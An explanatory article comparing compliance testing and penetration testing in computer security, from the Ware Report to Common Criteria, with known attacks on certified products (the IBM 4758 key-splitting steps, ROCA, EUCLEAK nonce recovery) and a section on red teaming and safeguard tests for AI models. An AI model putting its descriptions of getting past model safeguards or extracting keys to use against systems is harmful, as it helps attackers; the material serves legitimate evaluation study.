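# Compliance testing and penetration testing in computer security, and what their record suggests for AI evaluation

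## Two ways to test a system's security

Computer security is the work of protecting computers, and the information on them, from people who would steal, alter or disrupt them. Anyone who buys or runs a system needs justified confidence that its protections will hold, which specialists call "assurance". Much of it comes from two kinds of testing. In compliance testing (or conformance testing), an evaluator checks the system against requirements and test steps written beforehand. In open-ended testing, skilled people look for any way to defeat the system's protections, without a fixed list of tests. Both have existed for more than fifty years, and the companies and governments that test artificial intelligence (AI) models now use versions of them.

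### The policeman and the burglar

*Issues in Open Ended Vulnerability Testing* (Kelsey, 2006) distinguished compliance testing from open-ended testing for a committee drafting US guidelines for voting machines. John Kelsey worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes many technical standards. In Kelsey's account, compliance testing is a laboratory's check that a system has the security controls a standard requires. An open-ended tester checks whether those controls are enough to stop an attack, usually by trying to beat them.

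Event logs, which record what happens on a machine, are one example. A compliance evaluator confirms that the machine keeps a log and that the right kinds of event go into it. An open-ended tester checks whether the log actually captures those events, and whether an attacker could change it before anybody reads it. A machine could easily pass the first check and fail the second, because its log can have correct entries that anyone with a few minutes alone with the machine can rewrite.

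Kelsey compared the two kinds of testing to two ways of checking a house's security. The owner can ask a policeman to check that the doors, windows, locks and lighting are of good quality and correctly installed, or ask a professional burglar to try to get in and steal the television. Kelsey thought both were worth doing.

Penetration testing costs more than compliance testing, but Kelsey argued for it because no checklist can guarantee a secure system. Sound components can combine into an insecure system, engineers can install good controls incorrectly, and knowledge of attacks advances faster than committees revise their standards. Kelsey conceded that a checklist might have caught any of these problems if the people who wrote it had thought of them. Compliance testing is therefore limited by the foresight of those people, not by any class of flaw that a list cannot describe. Where a standard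 can name a control exactly, such as an approved encryption algorithm, a checklist is the more efficient way to check it.

### What each kind of test costs and what a pass means

Two laboratories that check the same system against the same standard should reach nearly the same verdict. Kelsey allowed for slight variation, since some reviewers are more diligent than others and some requirements are loosely worded. Open-ended tests are less repeatable because teams may use different tools and try different attacks. Kelsey noticed that teams attacking voting machines often came up with different attacks even when they had read each other's reports. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, reported a similar pattern from the US Air Force, where he served on teams that broke into military computers with permission. New people tended to find new holes after earlier teams had found all they could.

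A checklist is also finite, so a laboratory can quote a price for completing it. Open-ended testing has no obvious stopping point, because automated tools do only part of the work and the rest depends on people having ideas. In practice, it ends when the money runs out. Kelsey found it hard to imagine a proper test of a single voting system costing much less than $100,000, with a more thorough one costing two or three times that. Either would be in addition to the cost of compliance testing. Even then, the search would probably be incomplete. In the published attacks on voting machines that Kelsey had studied, the evaluators seemed to run out of time and resources long before they had found all the flaws.

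A pass means something different in each kind of test, and this is easy to forget. In a compliance test, it means that the system meets the standard, which another laboratory could check. In an open-ended test, it means that these particular testers found nothing serious with the time and access they had. Kelsey therefore wanted every public report to print in full the rules of engagement, which limit what the testers may touch, which roles they may play and how long they have. For instance, a team that may not play a corrupt poll worker will find no attacks that need one, and a reader who does not know about the restriction will be too reassured by the result.

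### Why neither kind can show that a system is secure

NIST's *Open Ended Vulnerability Testing for Software Independent Voting Systems* (2007), a follow-up to Kelsey's draft, says that vulnerability testing can falsify the claim that a system is secure but cannot verify it. It says the same of functional testing, in which an evaluator checks that features work as they should. One successful attack is enough to show that a system is insecure, but even if every attempted attack fails, one that nobody tried might succeed.

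*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) states the argument more exactly. Let Y be the set of systems that will never suffer a bad outcome, and let G be the set of systems that meet every goal on some list. An evaluator can use a compliance test to observe that a system belongs to G, but nobody can observe that a system belongs to Y, because the bad outcome may not have happened yet. People who write a standard would like to claim that G lies inside Y, so that meeting the goals is sufficient for security. A single system that meets every goal and is still compromised refutes that claim, but no number of surviving systems can establish it, since the next attacker may use a method the list doesn't cover.

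Open-ended testing is also incomplete, even though it isn't limited to a list. Schell pointed out that a complete search would mean running every possible program against the computer to see which ones broke through, and that the sun would burn out first. Any practical search covers only a small fraction of the possibilities. Fixing the flaws it finds doesn't guarantee security either. Honeywell, which made an operating system called Multics with an unusually careful security design, corrected all the implementation flaws that Schell's team had reported. The team then broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

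A working attack is enough to prove that a system is insecure, but a missed requirement is not, because the requirement may have been unnecessary. Herley mentions having used a six-letter lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, although many password rules would forbid it. A failed checklist item is therefore evidence of insecurity only to the extent that somebody can say what attack the gap allows.

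Schell hoped to use a third method, mathematical proof. He wanted to confine all the security functions to a small core of code, a "security kernel", with a design that engineers could prove correct. Herley notes that proofs in general start from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. Proofs can be very valuable, but their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions, and somebody still has to check whether the assumptions hold for the real machine.

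### From the Ware Report to Common Criteria

During the 1960s computers began to serve many users at once through separate terminals, so one person's secret files could be in the same memory as another person's program. In October 1967 the US Department of Defense organised a task force on the problem under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, recommended using both kinds of testing to certify every such system before it handled classified information. Experts would inspect and test how far the system conformed to written requirements, and competent outsiders would carry out a phase that "deliberately attempts to penetrate our best designs". The military called its authorised break-in squads "tiger teams". MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recount that a second expert panel, reporting in 1972,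 found that these teams had succeeded whenever they tried. In a test that ended that August, according to a history on Multicians, a website about Multics, the attackers took control of a Defense Intelligence Agency computer from a distant terminal. Schell wrote that every test he took part in found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On one IBM machine that held sensitive procurement files, the team only had to ask for the password file by name and the computer printed out the users' passwords.

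*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Pentagon turned in the late 1970s from building secure computers to writing criteria that commercial vendors could build to. It published these in 1983 as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, or Orange Book, with classes running from D (minimal protection) to A1 (verified design). The preface to the 1985 edition, the Department of Defense's *DoD Standard 5200.28*, describes the criteria as a "yardstick" for how much users could trust a system, and the text states that a product's rating did not amount to approval for use in any particular setting. Schell had already complained in 1979 that a computer could satisfy all the regulations and still be highly vulnerable. European countries wrote rival criteria, and in 1999 an international standard, Common Criteria, replaced both sets. Government staff had carried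 out Orange Book evaluations, but under Common Criteria the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, and a government body grants the certificate based on the laboratory's report (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012, *How Certification Systems Fail*).

### Fixed and open-ended tests of AI models

AI evaluation measures what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Its simplest tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. A benchmark might be a few thousand exam questions with an answer key, or several hundred harmful requests with a rule for counting the model's refusals. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the benchmark and compare the scores.

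Evaluators concerned about serious harm run two further kinds of test. Dangerous capability tests measure what a model could help someone with bad intentions do, such as find and exploit software flaws or, as a novice, follow the steps to make a biological weapon. Safeguard tests measure whether the developer's protections, which include training the model to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs, keep such a person from getting that help. A safeguard test more closely resembles penetration testing because someone tries to get past a barrier. A capability test may involve no barrier, and the reassuring result is that the model fails the task, although it can also fail because the evaluator set the task badly.

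Red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully, by hand or with automated tools. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to Cold War military simulations in which the enemy side was red. Security specialists borrowed it for staged attacks on buildings and networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models, mostly by typing. They tried, for example, to get a model to give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET objected that the term's meaning had narrowed in its move to AI. It argued that clever prompting is closer to stress testing than to a break-in, and leaves out attacks such as stealing the model or tampering with its training data. CSET also regarded red teaming as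 one phase of a broader testing process, and warned that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe or secure.

### Confirmatory and exploratory testing

Statisticians distinguish between confirmatory and exploratory work, and the distinction applies to both fields. In confirmatory work, researchers state a claim and fix the measurements and the criterion for success before they look at the results. They do this because people who choose a test after seeing the data can nearly always find one that the system passes. In exploratory work, researchers look first and hope to find a problem that nobody has named yet, so they need the freedom to follow up on whatever seems odd, which a fixed plan would not allow.

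Under this division, compliance tests and benchmarks are confirmatory, while penetration tests and most red teaming are exploratory. The categories fit only loosely, because whether a test is fixed is separate from whether it is hostile. The NIST researchers noted that vulnerability testing can also use a prepared test suite. The AI equivalent is a benchmark of known attack prompts, where every item is an attack but the tester doesn't search for new ones.

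Most real schemes mix the two methods. Ware's certification did so from the start, and Kelsey proposed adding open-ended testing to the checklists for voting machines, with some of the attackers' goals written down in advance. In the NIST paper's procedure, the attackers begin by reading the results of the earlier, systematic tests, because an interface that the laboratory tested poorly is a good place to look for flaws. They brainstorm ways to break in without judging them, strike out those that earlier testing has ruled out, rank the rest by likely damage and effort, and try the most promising. They then repeat the process with new ideas suggested by what they learned.

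Exploratory findings can also become part of confirmatory tests. When a red teamer discovers a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, an evaluator can save it and run it against every later model. This helps show whether an old vulnerability has returned. It is much less informative about a new model whose developer has seen the prompt and trained against it, because the model may refuse that wording but still comply with a different one.

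## How a Common Criteria evaluation works and what it catches

National authorities certified 382 products under Common Criteria in 2024, according to *CC Statistics 2024*, a yearly report from the Spanish testing laboratory jtsec. Smart card chips were the largest group, followed by network equipment and office printers. Vendors often seek certification because governments require it. In the United States, for example, vendors need a certificate to sell such products for national security systems.

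### One product from security target to certificate

Suppose a company has built a router, which directs traffic between networks, and wants to sell it to a government. The company first writes a security target, a document that states what the laboratory will examine and what security claims the company makes for it. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The company lists the threats to the router, such as someone intercepting its traffic, along with any security policies that users must follow and its assumptions about the surroundings, such as a locked room and trained operators. It then sets objectives for countering the threats and divides them between the router and its surroundings. Finally, it turns the router's objectives into precise requirements from a standard catalogue, which covers areas such as audit logs,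 cryptography and user logins.

This division largely fixes the evaluation boundary, the line between what the laboratory examines and what it assumes to be safe. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of failed and flawed evaluations written by a former evaluator at an accredited US laboratory, describes how vendors get the boundary wrong. If a company states that the customer's directory server will check passwords, for example, the laboratory assumes that it will and doesn't test password checking. One such delegation may be reasonable, but a security target with many of them leaves little to evaluate. If the boundary is too wide, the company must supply design documents for parts it didn't make, such as another firm's software library, and the evaluation stalls while the company tries to get them.

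The company sends the router to a commercial laboratory with its manuals, a specification of its security interfaces and records that identify the exact firmware version. The evaluators follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), a 471-page manual that breaks each requirement into "work units", the individual checks they must make and document. They unpack the router and follow the company's own instructions to reach the "evaluated configuration", the exact settings the certificate will cover. Patel describes this as the first field test of the instructions. Steps are sometimes missing or out of order, and a mistake can end in a factory reset.

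Once the router is in the right state, the evaluators run their tests and look for vulnerabilities. They save a recording of the network traffic and screenshots for each test so that a reviewer can reconstruct what happened. The laboratory then sends its report to the national body that runs the scheme. Some national bodies review the work in stages. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, for example, has separate reviews for the design analysis, the testing and the final evaluation. If the reviewers are satisfied, the national body issues a certificate and publishes the security target and a certification report, but buyers do not see the laboratory's own report.

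The certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of the router, in one configuration, against the claims in its security target, using the official methodology, and that a national body reviewed the work. It doesn't cover features outside the evaluation boundary, even if customers use those features most. It also stops applying when an owner takes the router out of the evaluated configuration or installs a new version of its software.

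When the company releases a security patch, owners must therefore choose between installing it and running an uncertified version, or keeping the certified version with its known flaw. Schemes have procedures for extending a certificate to small updates, but Patel finds them too slow to keep up with attackers.

### Seven assurance levels and the US alternative

The evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7, is the traditional measure of how thoroughly a laboratory examines a product. The names below come from ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the final draft of the part of the standard that defines the levels. AVA_VAN is the standard's label for vulnerability analysis, and the last column gives the strength of attacker that the product must resist.

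| Level | Official name | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
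| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

At EAL1 the laboratory can work from the product and its manuals without the developer's help. From EAL4 the developer must also hand over the implementation, such as source code, and from EAL6 a mathematical model of the security rules. A higher level means a more thorough examination, not necessarily a more secure product. Sun and colleagues point out that levels are comparable only between products that claim the same security features. A router that passed EAL4 on its logging alone could easily be less secure than one that passed EAL2 on its logging, logins and encryption.

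The US scheme has dropped the levels. It accepts only evaluations against a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one category of product, and requires "exact conformance". The router's security target must match the profile for network devices requirement by requirement, and the company can choose only among the options the profile allows. Network Device iTC's *Supporting Document* (2025), written by a group of vendors, laboratories, government agencies and academics, contains the current test instructions for network devices, which are also public. A company can therefore run the laboratory's tests on its own router first, although Patel says many first-time vendors don't know this.

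In jtsec's figures for 2024, all 73 US certificates and 31 of Canada's 33 used a protection profile with no level. France, the Netherlands and Germany issued most of theirs at EAL4 or above. Patel describes the drawback of each approach. Exact conformance makes certified products in one category comparable, but none is examined more deeply than the others. The levels allow more depth, but two vendors can make different claims for similar products and both receive an EAL4 certificate. More than thirty countries belong to the international recognition agreement, but Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products*, a laboratory's guide, says it covers certificates only up to EAL2.

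### Cost, time and the new rules

*How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates from an earlier review that an evaluation takes six months to a year and costs about $250,000 on average. Kelsey thought a thorough open-ended test of a voting system would cost about the same in 2006. The price depends heavily on the level. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, older lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, put EAL2 at $100,000 to $170,000 and EAL4 at $300,000 to $750,000. Evaluations against a protection profile tend to be cheaper because the vendor has less to write. Canada's scheme expects laboratories to finish within six months after the scheme lists a product as under evaluation.

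Sun and colleagues also surveyed vendors and other organisations in late 2021. Of the roughly sixty people who answered the questions on obstacles to certification, 61% said evaluation took too long compared with the life of the product, and 54% said it cost too much for the benefit. One complained that the approved release was years old by the time the certificate arrived. The researchers recruited many participants through Common Criteria conferences and user groups, so the complaints came mainly from people who had dealt with the scheme.

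Common Criteria (2022) was the standard's first major revision since 2017, and it made exact conformance part of the international text. According to atsec (2024), a testing laboratory, schemes stopped accepting most new evaluations under the old version after 30 June 2024, but they accept exact-conformance evaluations under it until 31 December 2026. Old protection profiles remain usable for a year after that. ISO (2026) published a new edition of the part on assurance levels in April, mainly to correct mistakes and tidy the terminology.

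The European Union has moved its members to a common scheme, the EUCC. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/482 keeps Common Criteria as the standard but sorts certificates into two levels, "substantial" and "high". According to atsec, which also runs a certification body under the scheme, a product evaluated to AVA_VAN.4 counts as "high", and the EU's national schemes lost the power to issue new certificates at the start of March 2026. The scheme is still small. The sec-certs index listed 36 EUCC entries in 2026, with certificates that last five years. A December 2025 amendment defines which later changes to a product count as major or minor. This should at least make it clearer which patches a product can receive without losing its certificate.

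### How evaluators score an attack

Most of the evaluation checks whether the router does what the company claims. Only the vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN, resembles an attack. The evaluator searches public sources for known flaws in the router and similar products, uses the results and the company's documents to think of possible attacks, and tries the plausible ones.

The evaluator searches more deeply at higher levels. At AVA_VAN.1 and 2, the evaluator needs to know what appears in security mailing lists and bulletins. From AVA_VAN.3 up, the search extends to conference papers and university theses. At AVA_VAN.3, the evaluator also follows up on anything in the documents that looks suspicious, such as a needlessly complicated interface. At AVA_VAN.4 and 5, the evaluator must search all the evidence according to a plan made in advance.

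The Common Criteria methodology has pages of suggestions for this work. One is to find out what happens when someone fills the audit log, which is close to what Kelsey wanted open-ended testers to do with voting machines. Evaluators also look for mistakes in how the product uses cryptographic algorithms, but the methodology excludes the search for weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

A successful attack doesn't automatically fail the router. The evaluator first works out its attack potential, a score for how much the attack demands of an attacker. The methodology gives points for five factors:

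| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and exploit it | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; three months 10; rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
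| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

An attack with a total of 0 to 9 is rated "basic", 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high" and 25 or more "beyond high". The router fails if any attack rated at or below the level it claims to resist succeeds.

Take an invented attack. The evaluator discovers that the router's administration page mishandles a malformed request, so that anyone on the office network can take control without a password. The scoring goes like this:

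1. Finding the flaw and building a working attack took three weeks, which falls under "up to a month" and scores 4.
2. The work needed someone who understands the router's internals well enough to devise a new attack. That is an expert, for 6 more points and a running total of 10.
3. The evaluator used only the public manuals and firmware, which adds nothing.
4. The attacker needs one router to practise on and an hour on the victim's network. This counts as easy access and brings the total to 11.
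5. A laptop and free software are standard equipment, so the final score is 11.

The attack is therefore rated enhanced-basic. The router fails AVA_VAN.3 and everything above it, so it cannot have an EAL4 certificate. It still meets AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, so on the points alone it could receive an EAL2 or EAL3 certificate even though the evaluator has a working attack that takes it over. The methodology's term for such a flaw is "residual vulnerability". In practice the company would probably fix it, but passing at a given level doesn't mean that no attack worked.

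The result also depends on the evaluator's judgement. If the evaluator decides that the attack required only a proficient person, the score falls to 8 and the router fails at every level. If the attack needs design documents that the company shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, the score rises to 14 and the router passes at EAL4. The methodology states that its values are "not mathematically proven", allows evaluators to choose numbers between those in the table and tells them to seek guidance from the national body. It also warns that several flaws that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit in combination.

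A score can also go out of date. The methodology acknowledges that people sometimes write attack tools and distribute them freely, so that others need little expertise. If somebody published the router attack as a ready-made program, a layman could run it in an hour, and the attack would score 1 even though the router had not changed.

The methodology's worked example is a terminal that users unlock with a four- to six-digit number. Digits can't repeat and simple sequences aren't allowed, so the worst case, a four-digit number, leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possibilities. An attacker who avoids locking the terminal can try sixty an hour and will need about 42 hours on average. The example gives this attack a score of 1, although a strict reading of the table seems to give 2, one point for the time and one for easy access. Either way, the mechanism is far too weak to pass. The scoring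 usefully turns a vague worry about short PINs into a calculation that another evaluator can check.

Attack potential has to be scored differently for different technologies. Smart-card evaluators use their own table, which scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips. In March 2026, the committee that maintains the standard listed a project to apply attack potential to deep learning, the technique behind current AI models (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2026).

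### What evaluators catch

Patel gives the best description of what Common Criteria testing finds. Many of the examples concern encrypted connections. Before two computers can exchange encrypted data, they must agree on a cipher suite, a named combination of algorithms. In one of Patel's illustrations, a security target lists twelve cipher suites, but only nine work when the evaluator offers them to the device one at a time. In another, the company claims that the device rejects an outdated version of the encryption protocol, but the device accepts it.

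The most serious example involves certificate chains, the series of digital signatures used to verify a computer's identity. The evaluator builds a chain with an invalid link and presents it to the device, which should reject it but sometimes accepts it. An attacker might be able to exploit that mistake to impersonate a server the device trusts.

Companies rarely make these false claims on purpose. Patel says they copy security targets from earlier products, or write them from specification sheets rather than from the version they send to the laboratory. In other cases the feature exists, but following the instructions for reaching the evaluated configuration turns it off. Some security settings are also lost when a device restarts, so evaluators restart it and check them.

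Some of these discrepancies matter more than others. A missing cipher suite makes the security target wrong but doesn't let an attacker in, so a penetration tester would have little reason to look for it. Accepting a broken certificate chain or an obsolete protocol is a real weakness. A checklist is a good way to find both kinds because the evaluator tests every claim, even the dull ones, and has to see the device refuse what it should. The device must also refuse for the right reason, so a router doesn't pass if it rejects a broken chain because of an unrelated error.

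The vulnerability analysis catches flaws that a product inherits from software libraries other people wrote. Most products contain such libraries, and old ones have published vulnerabilities. Patel says the search of public sources reliably finds these flaws if the company provides an honest list of components. But the evaluator can't look up an undisclosed library, and some certified products have still turned out to contain simple, obvious flaws.

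Patel acknowledges that the testing is thin in places. Evaluators do less testing of connections that a router starts, because these are much harder to test than connections started by the evaluator's computer. Some requirements concern what happens when a component fails, and evaluators may need a specially modified version of the product to cause the failure. The instructions also have them test one requirement at a time, so nobody checks how two features behave together. The certificate doesn't show how thoroughly each requirement was tested.

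This account is a qualitative study, and Patel makes no claims about how often any of these failures occur. The first-hand experience comes from one evaluator at one laboratory in the US scheme between 2019 and 2021. Because of client confidentiality, the example of the twelve cipher suites is a generalised illustration, not a case that a reader can look up. Where possible, Patel ties each type of failure to public documents, such as a Canadian security target whose revision history records a wider boundary after the certifier's comments. Vulnerability analysis is the subject furthest from Patel's own work, so the point about inherited flaws relies more on published sources than the points about encryption do. Still, Patel describes specifically how the tests expose each discrepancy, and a former evaluator would seem to have little reason to invent such mundane ones.

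### Do organisations that pass a checklist suffer fewer attacks?

A laboratory can find discrepancies without preventing attacks. Some figures on attacks exist for Cyber Essentials, a much simpler British scheme that certifies organisations instead of products. Its checklist has five parts: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malicious software and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews the answers. The "Plus" version adds independent testing. The scheme is meant to stop common attacks that use freely available tools, and offers no assurance against a skilled attacker who has chosen a particular target.

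The *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned from Pye Tait Consulting, cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues. In that study, the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, while none were mitigated without them. This is encouraging, but it concerns vulnerabilities rather than break-ins. It also assumes that the controls are in place, and an organisation that assesses itself may be wrong about that.

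The insurance figures come closer to measuring harm. Pye Tait Consulting reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same cyber insurance policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a later figure of 92%, based on data from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. In a speech covered by The Record, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, quoted the 92% figure and concluded that "Cyber Essentials is working".

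That conclusion goes too far, because organisations choose whether to become certified. In February 2024, The Record put the number of certified organisations at just over 31,000, less than 1% of the more than five million that were eligible. Such a small group is unlikely to be typical. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. The users rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for the others, and 76% of the users had taken precautions beyond the five controls. Most of the users thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. Pye Tait Consulting suggests that such organisations may be "more predisposed" to good security, although it suspects overconfidence in the answers.

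Suppose that uncertified organisations make 100 claims and an equal number of certified ones make 20. If the certified organisations were already more careful and would have made only 50 claims without the scheme, then the scheme cut their claims by 60%, not 80%. If they would have made only 20 anyway, the scheme had no effect. We can't tell from the insurance figures which of these cases is true.

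Comparing holders of the same policy removes differences in cover, but not differences between the policyholders. Certified organisations can get the insurance free with their certificate, while others may buy it because they expect trouble. Some certified organisations may forget they are insured and never claim. Certification could also cause some of the concern reported in the survey, since the process makes people think about attacks. If so, the survey overstates how different the two groups were at the start.

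There is also some evidence that the group isn't purely self-selected. The most common main reason users gave for first getting certified was that government contracts required it (35%). These organisations didn't necessarily care more about security than others, though firms that win government contracts may be better run in other ways. The checklist probably prevents some common attacks, because its controls block known routes in and the gap in claims is large, but how many it prevents is much less certain. Researchers could get a better estimate than any of the figures above by comparing firms that had to certify for a contract with similar firms whose contracts fell just outside the rule.

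## What certified products got wrong, and why the evaluations missed it

Researchers have found serious flaws in certified products, including some with the highest ratings. Some flaws were in parts that no evaluator had examined, and others could be exploited only with an attack that few people knew about at the time. Some remained because vendors couldn't change the certified version without another evaluation, and some laboratories had little reason to search thoroughly. Most failures have more than one of these causes, but a few cases show each of them clearly.

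### A boundary in the wrong place: the IBM 4758

Banks keep their most valuable encryption keys in hardware security modules, small tamper-resistant computers that use the keys without revealing them. The IBM 4758 was the first to reach level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. Its defences included layers of tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. In 2001 Mike Bond of the University of Cambridge published an attack that extracted the keys without defeating any of these defences. Murdoch, Bond and colleagues explain how it worked.

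The evaluators had examined the hardware and its core software, but not the IBM banking program that ran on top. That program enforced the rules the banks cared about, most importantly that no employee acting alone could learn a key. It released a strong key only after encrypting it under another strong key.

The module used an encryption method called DES, which has 56-bit keys. There are 2⁵⁶ of these, or about 72 quadrillion, and by 2001 an attacker could try them all. Banks therefore used triple DES, which takes two such keys, L and R. It encrypts with L, decrypts with R and encrypts with L again, so an attacker has to find 112 key bits. If L and R are the same, the decryption cancels the first encryption and the result is ordinary DES. This let the module work with older machines by treating a 56-bit key as a 112-bit key with identical halves.

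The banking program didn't bind the two halves together, so an attacker with access to its commands could do the following:

1. Have the module generate two weak keys, with halves AA and BB.
2. Find A and B by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001.
3. Combine the left half of the first key with the right half of the second to make AB. Its halves differ, so the program accepts it as strong.
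4. Ask the module to release the bank's keys encrypted under AB, which the rules allow.
5. Decrypt them, since both halves of AB are known.

The search takes at most 2 × 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ attempts, compared with 2¹¹² for a real triple-DES key.

The evaluators missed this flaw because nobody had asked them to examine the program. Anderson and Fuloria (2009), in *Certification and Evaluation*, report that most of IBM's customers didn't know the certificate covered only the hardware, and that IBM did little to correct them. The 1970 Ware Report had advised caution about combining certified and uncertified parts, because it was doubtful that tests could "adequately establish the integrity of boundaries" between them.

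A product can also be insecure when every part of it is certified. The Athena IDProtect smart card and the Atmel cryptographic library inside it both had Common Criteria certificates. The library offered secure and fast versions of its elliptic-curve functions, and its security target stated that the fast versions lacked protection against attackers who measure a card's power use. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) relays the likely explanation that the card used the fast versions by mistake. Attackers could then recover the card's private key by measuring how long it took to sign messages, an attack called Minerva. The combination was insecure even though each part could have matched its own documents.

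### Attacks the evaluators didn't know: ROCA and EUCLEAK

Infineon, a German company, makes security chips for identity cards, passports and computers. In 2017 researchers published a flaw called ROCA in the library that many of these chips used to generate RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and it is secure only while nobody can work out what they are. Infineon's library chose primes in a way that left a statistical pattern in the public key, and the researchers found a practical way to recover the primes from such a key without physical access to the chip.

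Matyas and Svenda (2026), two of ROCA's discoverers, put the number of affected devices at more than a billion in their talk *sec-certs*. The chips were certified at high assurance levels. Patel points out that those evaluations had claimed resistance to attackers with high attack potential, so a low assurance level does not explain why they missed the flaw. In Patel's view, the difficulty is that the methodology can require an evaluator to search, form hypotheses and test them, but cannot prescribe how to find a flaw that nobody has thought of.

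Infineon's chips had another flaw that lasted longer. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed how to copy a YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they log in. The device signs messages with a method called ECDSA. For each signature it picks a new random number k, derives a public value r from it, and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

where h is a digest of the message, d is the private key and N is a public constant. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key: d = (sk − h)/r mod N.

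Infineon's library computed k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose timing depends on the numbers involved. Roche held a probe near the chip, recorded its electromagnetic signal and worked out the timings. Infineon had tried to prevent this by first multiplying k by a random 32-bit number. But there are only about 4.3 billion such numbers, so an attacker who recovers the product can try them all.

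The attacker has to open the device and measure it for a few minutes with expensive equipment. The calculations afterwards took Roche about a day. Roche still advises people to use a YubiKey, because the attack needs physical access and the keys protect against fake login pages, a much more common threat.

The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations. In the conference talk *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) counts 77 certification reports on 18 chips, plus 27 reports on smaller changes.

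The attack's novelty only partly excuses the evaluators. Roche believes that nobody had attacked this form of the algorithm through its physical signals before, but researchers had already attacked a variant of it. In 2019 Minerva and a similar attack, TPM-Fail, recovered ECDSA keys from timing, and TPM-Fail did so on a certified chip from another manufacturer, STMicroelectronics. After that, evaluators had good reason to check every step of an ECDSA signature for timing differences, yet Infineon's chips kept passing for several years.

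Even if the evaluators had found the flaw, the chip might still have passed. Roche's project ran from 2022 to 2024. The general Common Criteria scoring table gives 25 points to an attack that takes an expert more than six months, and no product has to resist an attack with that score. The official score may well have been lower, because smart-card evaluators use a different table and the project may have taken less work than its dates suggest.

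### Patches and the certified version

Infineon had already written a patch when Roche published the attack in September 2024. But Roche's company, NinjaLab, said that as far as it knew, the patched library had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation, so customers who had to buy certified chips could not get the corrected software for a while.

The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which had certified many of the chips, then issued three new certificates covering the updated software on Infineon's Trusted Platform Modules, chips that protect a computer's cryptographic keys. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that the BSI was still analysing other products based on Infineon chips, and that some might not be updatable, which would leave their owners to manage the risk. By March 2025 Roche knew of corrected library versions for all four affected chip families except the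 oldest, which includes the YubiKey's chip. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had avoided the wait by switching to its own library in May 2024.

Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 maintenance updates, which extend a certificate to cover small changes to a product. All 25 were for products that had acquired a known vulnerability since certification. One update came three years after the certificate and fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Several updates claimed that the flaws lay outside the evaluation boundary, but the reasoning was in a confidential report, so outsiders couldn't check it.

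The Ware Report had anticipated much of this. It proposed three kinds of certification:

- **Design certification** would establish that the safeguards in the hardware and software worked and were adequate together.
- **Installation certification** would check that those safeguards were present and working at the actual site, including its communication links, and that the organisation's procedures supported them.
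- **Recertification** would repeat some of the work periodically, as circumstances required.

Murdoch and colleagues classify the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and Common Criteria as design certification only. Installation certification largely disappeared from these schemes. Visa and Mastercard include some installation tests in their own programmes but don't publish the results. An inspector at a bank might at least have asked whether anyone had examined the program on the IBM 4758, but that might not have exposed the half-key flaw.

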